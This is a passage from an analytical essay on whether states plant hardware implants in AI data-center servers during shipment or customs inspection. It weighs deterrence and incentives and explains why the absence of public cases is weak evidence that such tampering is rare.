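RAND notes that states often gain access to people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection. In one of its examples, US border officials pressured an American employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory into letting them search a NASA-issued phone. A developer's laptop may hold passwords that open the whole cluster, and a state can copy its contents without an implant. The advantage of interdiction over these methods is that the state can alter the machine before the developer has its own guards and monitoring around it.

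The main deterrent for a host state is what it would lose if someone found the implant. Developers might cancel data centers, and the exporting state might stop licensing chips or sharing intelligence. If exposure would cost the host state $10 billion, even a 1% chance of being caught would mean an expected loss of $100 million, probably far more than the operation itself would cost. A hostile state that expects no investment or chips has less to lose.

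This deterrent is weaker if the host expects the matter to stay private. A developer that has spent billions on a building can't easily move it, and might prefer a quiet settlement to a public accusation. Its home government might also keep quiet to protect its alliance with the host. If a rack has passed through several countries, each can blame another, though a long, unexplained delay in one country's customs warehouse would make that harder.

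The host may also want an implant in case of a future dispute. Nevo points out that a backdoor planted for use in wartime would not affect a company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. An implant that sends nothing for years is also harder to find than one that is stealing data. But developers replace AI servers every few years, so the host would have to expect the dispute to come while the machine was still in use.

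The presence of the NSA's TAREX staff in Germany and South Korea suggests that an alliance may not prevent tampering. But a host government would not necessarily treat a company it had courted for years the same way. Governments have strong reasons to spy on one another, while a host that wants more data centers needs private companies to trust it.

An exporting state's choice depends partly on whether the buyer is domestic or foreign. The state can often use a court order to get information from a developer based in its own country, so it has less need to tamper with that developer's servers. It can't use such an order on a foreign buyer, and interdiction may be its last chance to get physical access to the equipment before it leaves the country. If the tampering is exposed, most of the harm falls on the exporting state's manufacturers, as Cisco complained in 2014.

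### What the lack of public cases can show

Nobody has publicly documented a state putting a data-stealing implant in an AI server in transit. The lack of documented cases is much weaker evidence that this rarely happens if victims usually don't find implants or don't report them.

If each of *n* operations has an independent probability *p* of becoming public, the chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, ten operations would all stay hidden about 90% of the time, and 100 would all stay hidden 37% of the time. When *p* is 10%, ten would all stay hidden 35% of the time, and 100 almost never would. The public record is therefore strong evidence against a very large campaign but weak evidence against a handful of careful operations.

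*p* is probably low. The Soviet typewriter bugs escaped trained inspectors for years, and outsiders learned of the NSA's interdictions from a leak, not from a customer who found an implant. Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019) quotes Huang as saying that checking hardware as thoroughly as software would mean inspecting every transistor and wire, which would probably destroy the hardware. Cisco searched its routers for spy chips and found none, but acknowledged that it didn't know what the NSA's would look like. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

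Those experts were talking about all kinds of attack, so secrecy alone can't explain why there are so many more public cases of hacking than of interdiction. Part of the difference is probably real, because hacking is cheaper and easier to repeat. But hacking leaves logs, and a large industry investigates them. Few companies take a working server apart to look for an implant, so a count of known cases exaggerates how much more common hacking is.

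The formula also assumes that each operation is exposed independently. But one leak or discovered implant can expose many operations at once, as happened with the NSA documents and the typewriters. A state could therefore run dozens of interdictions with no public cases until one defector or technician revealed them all, so a long period without cases is less reassuring than the calculation suggests.
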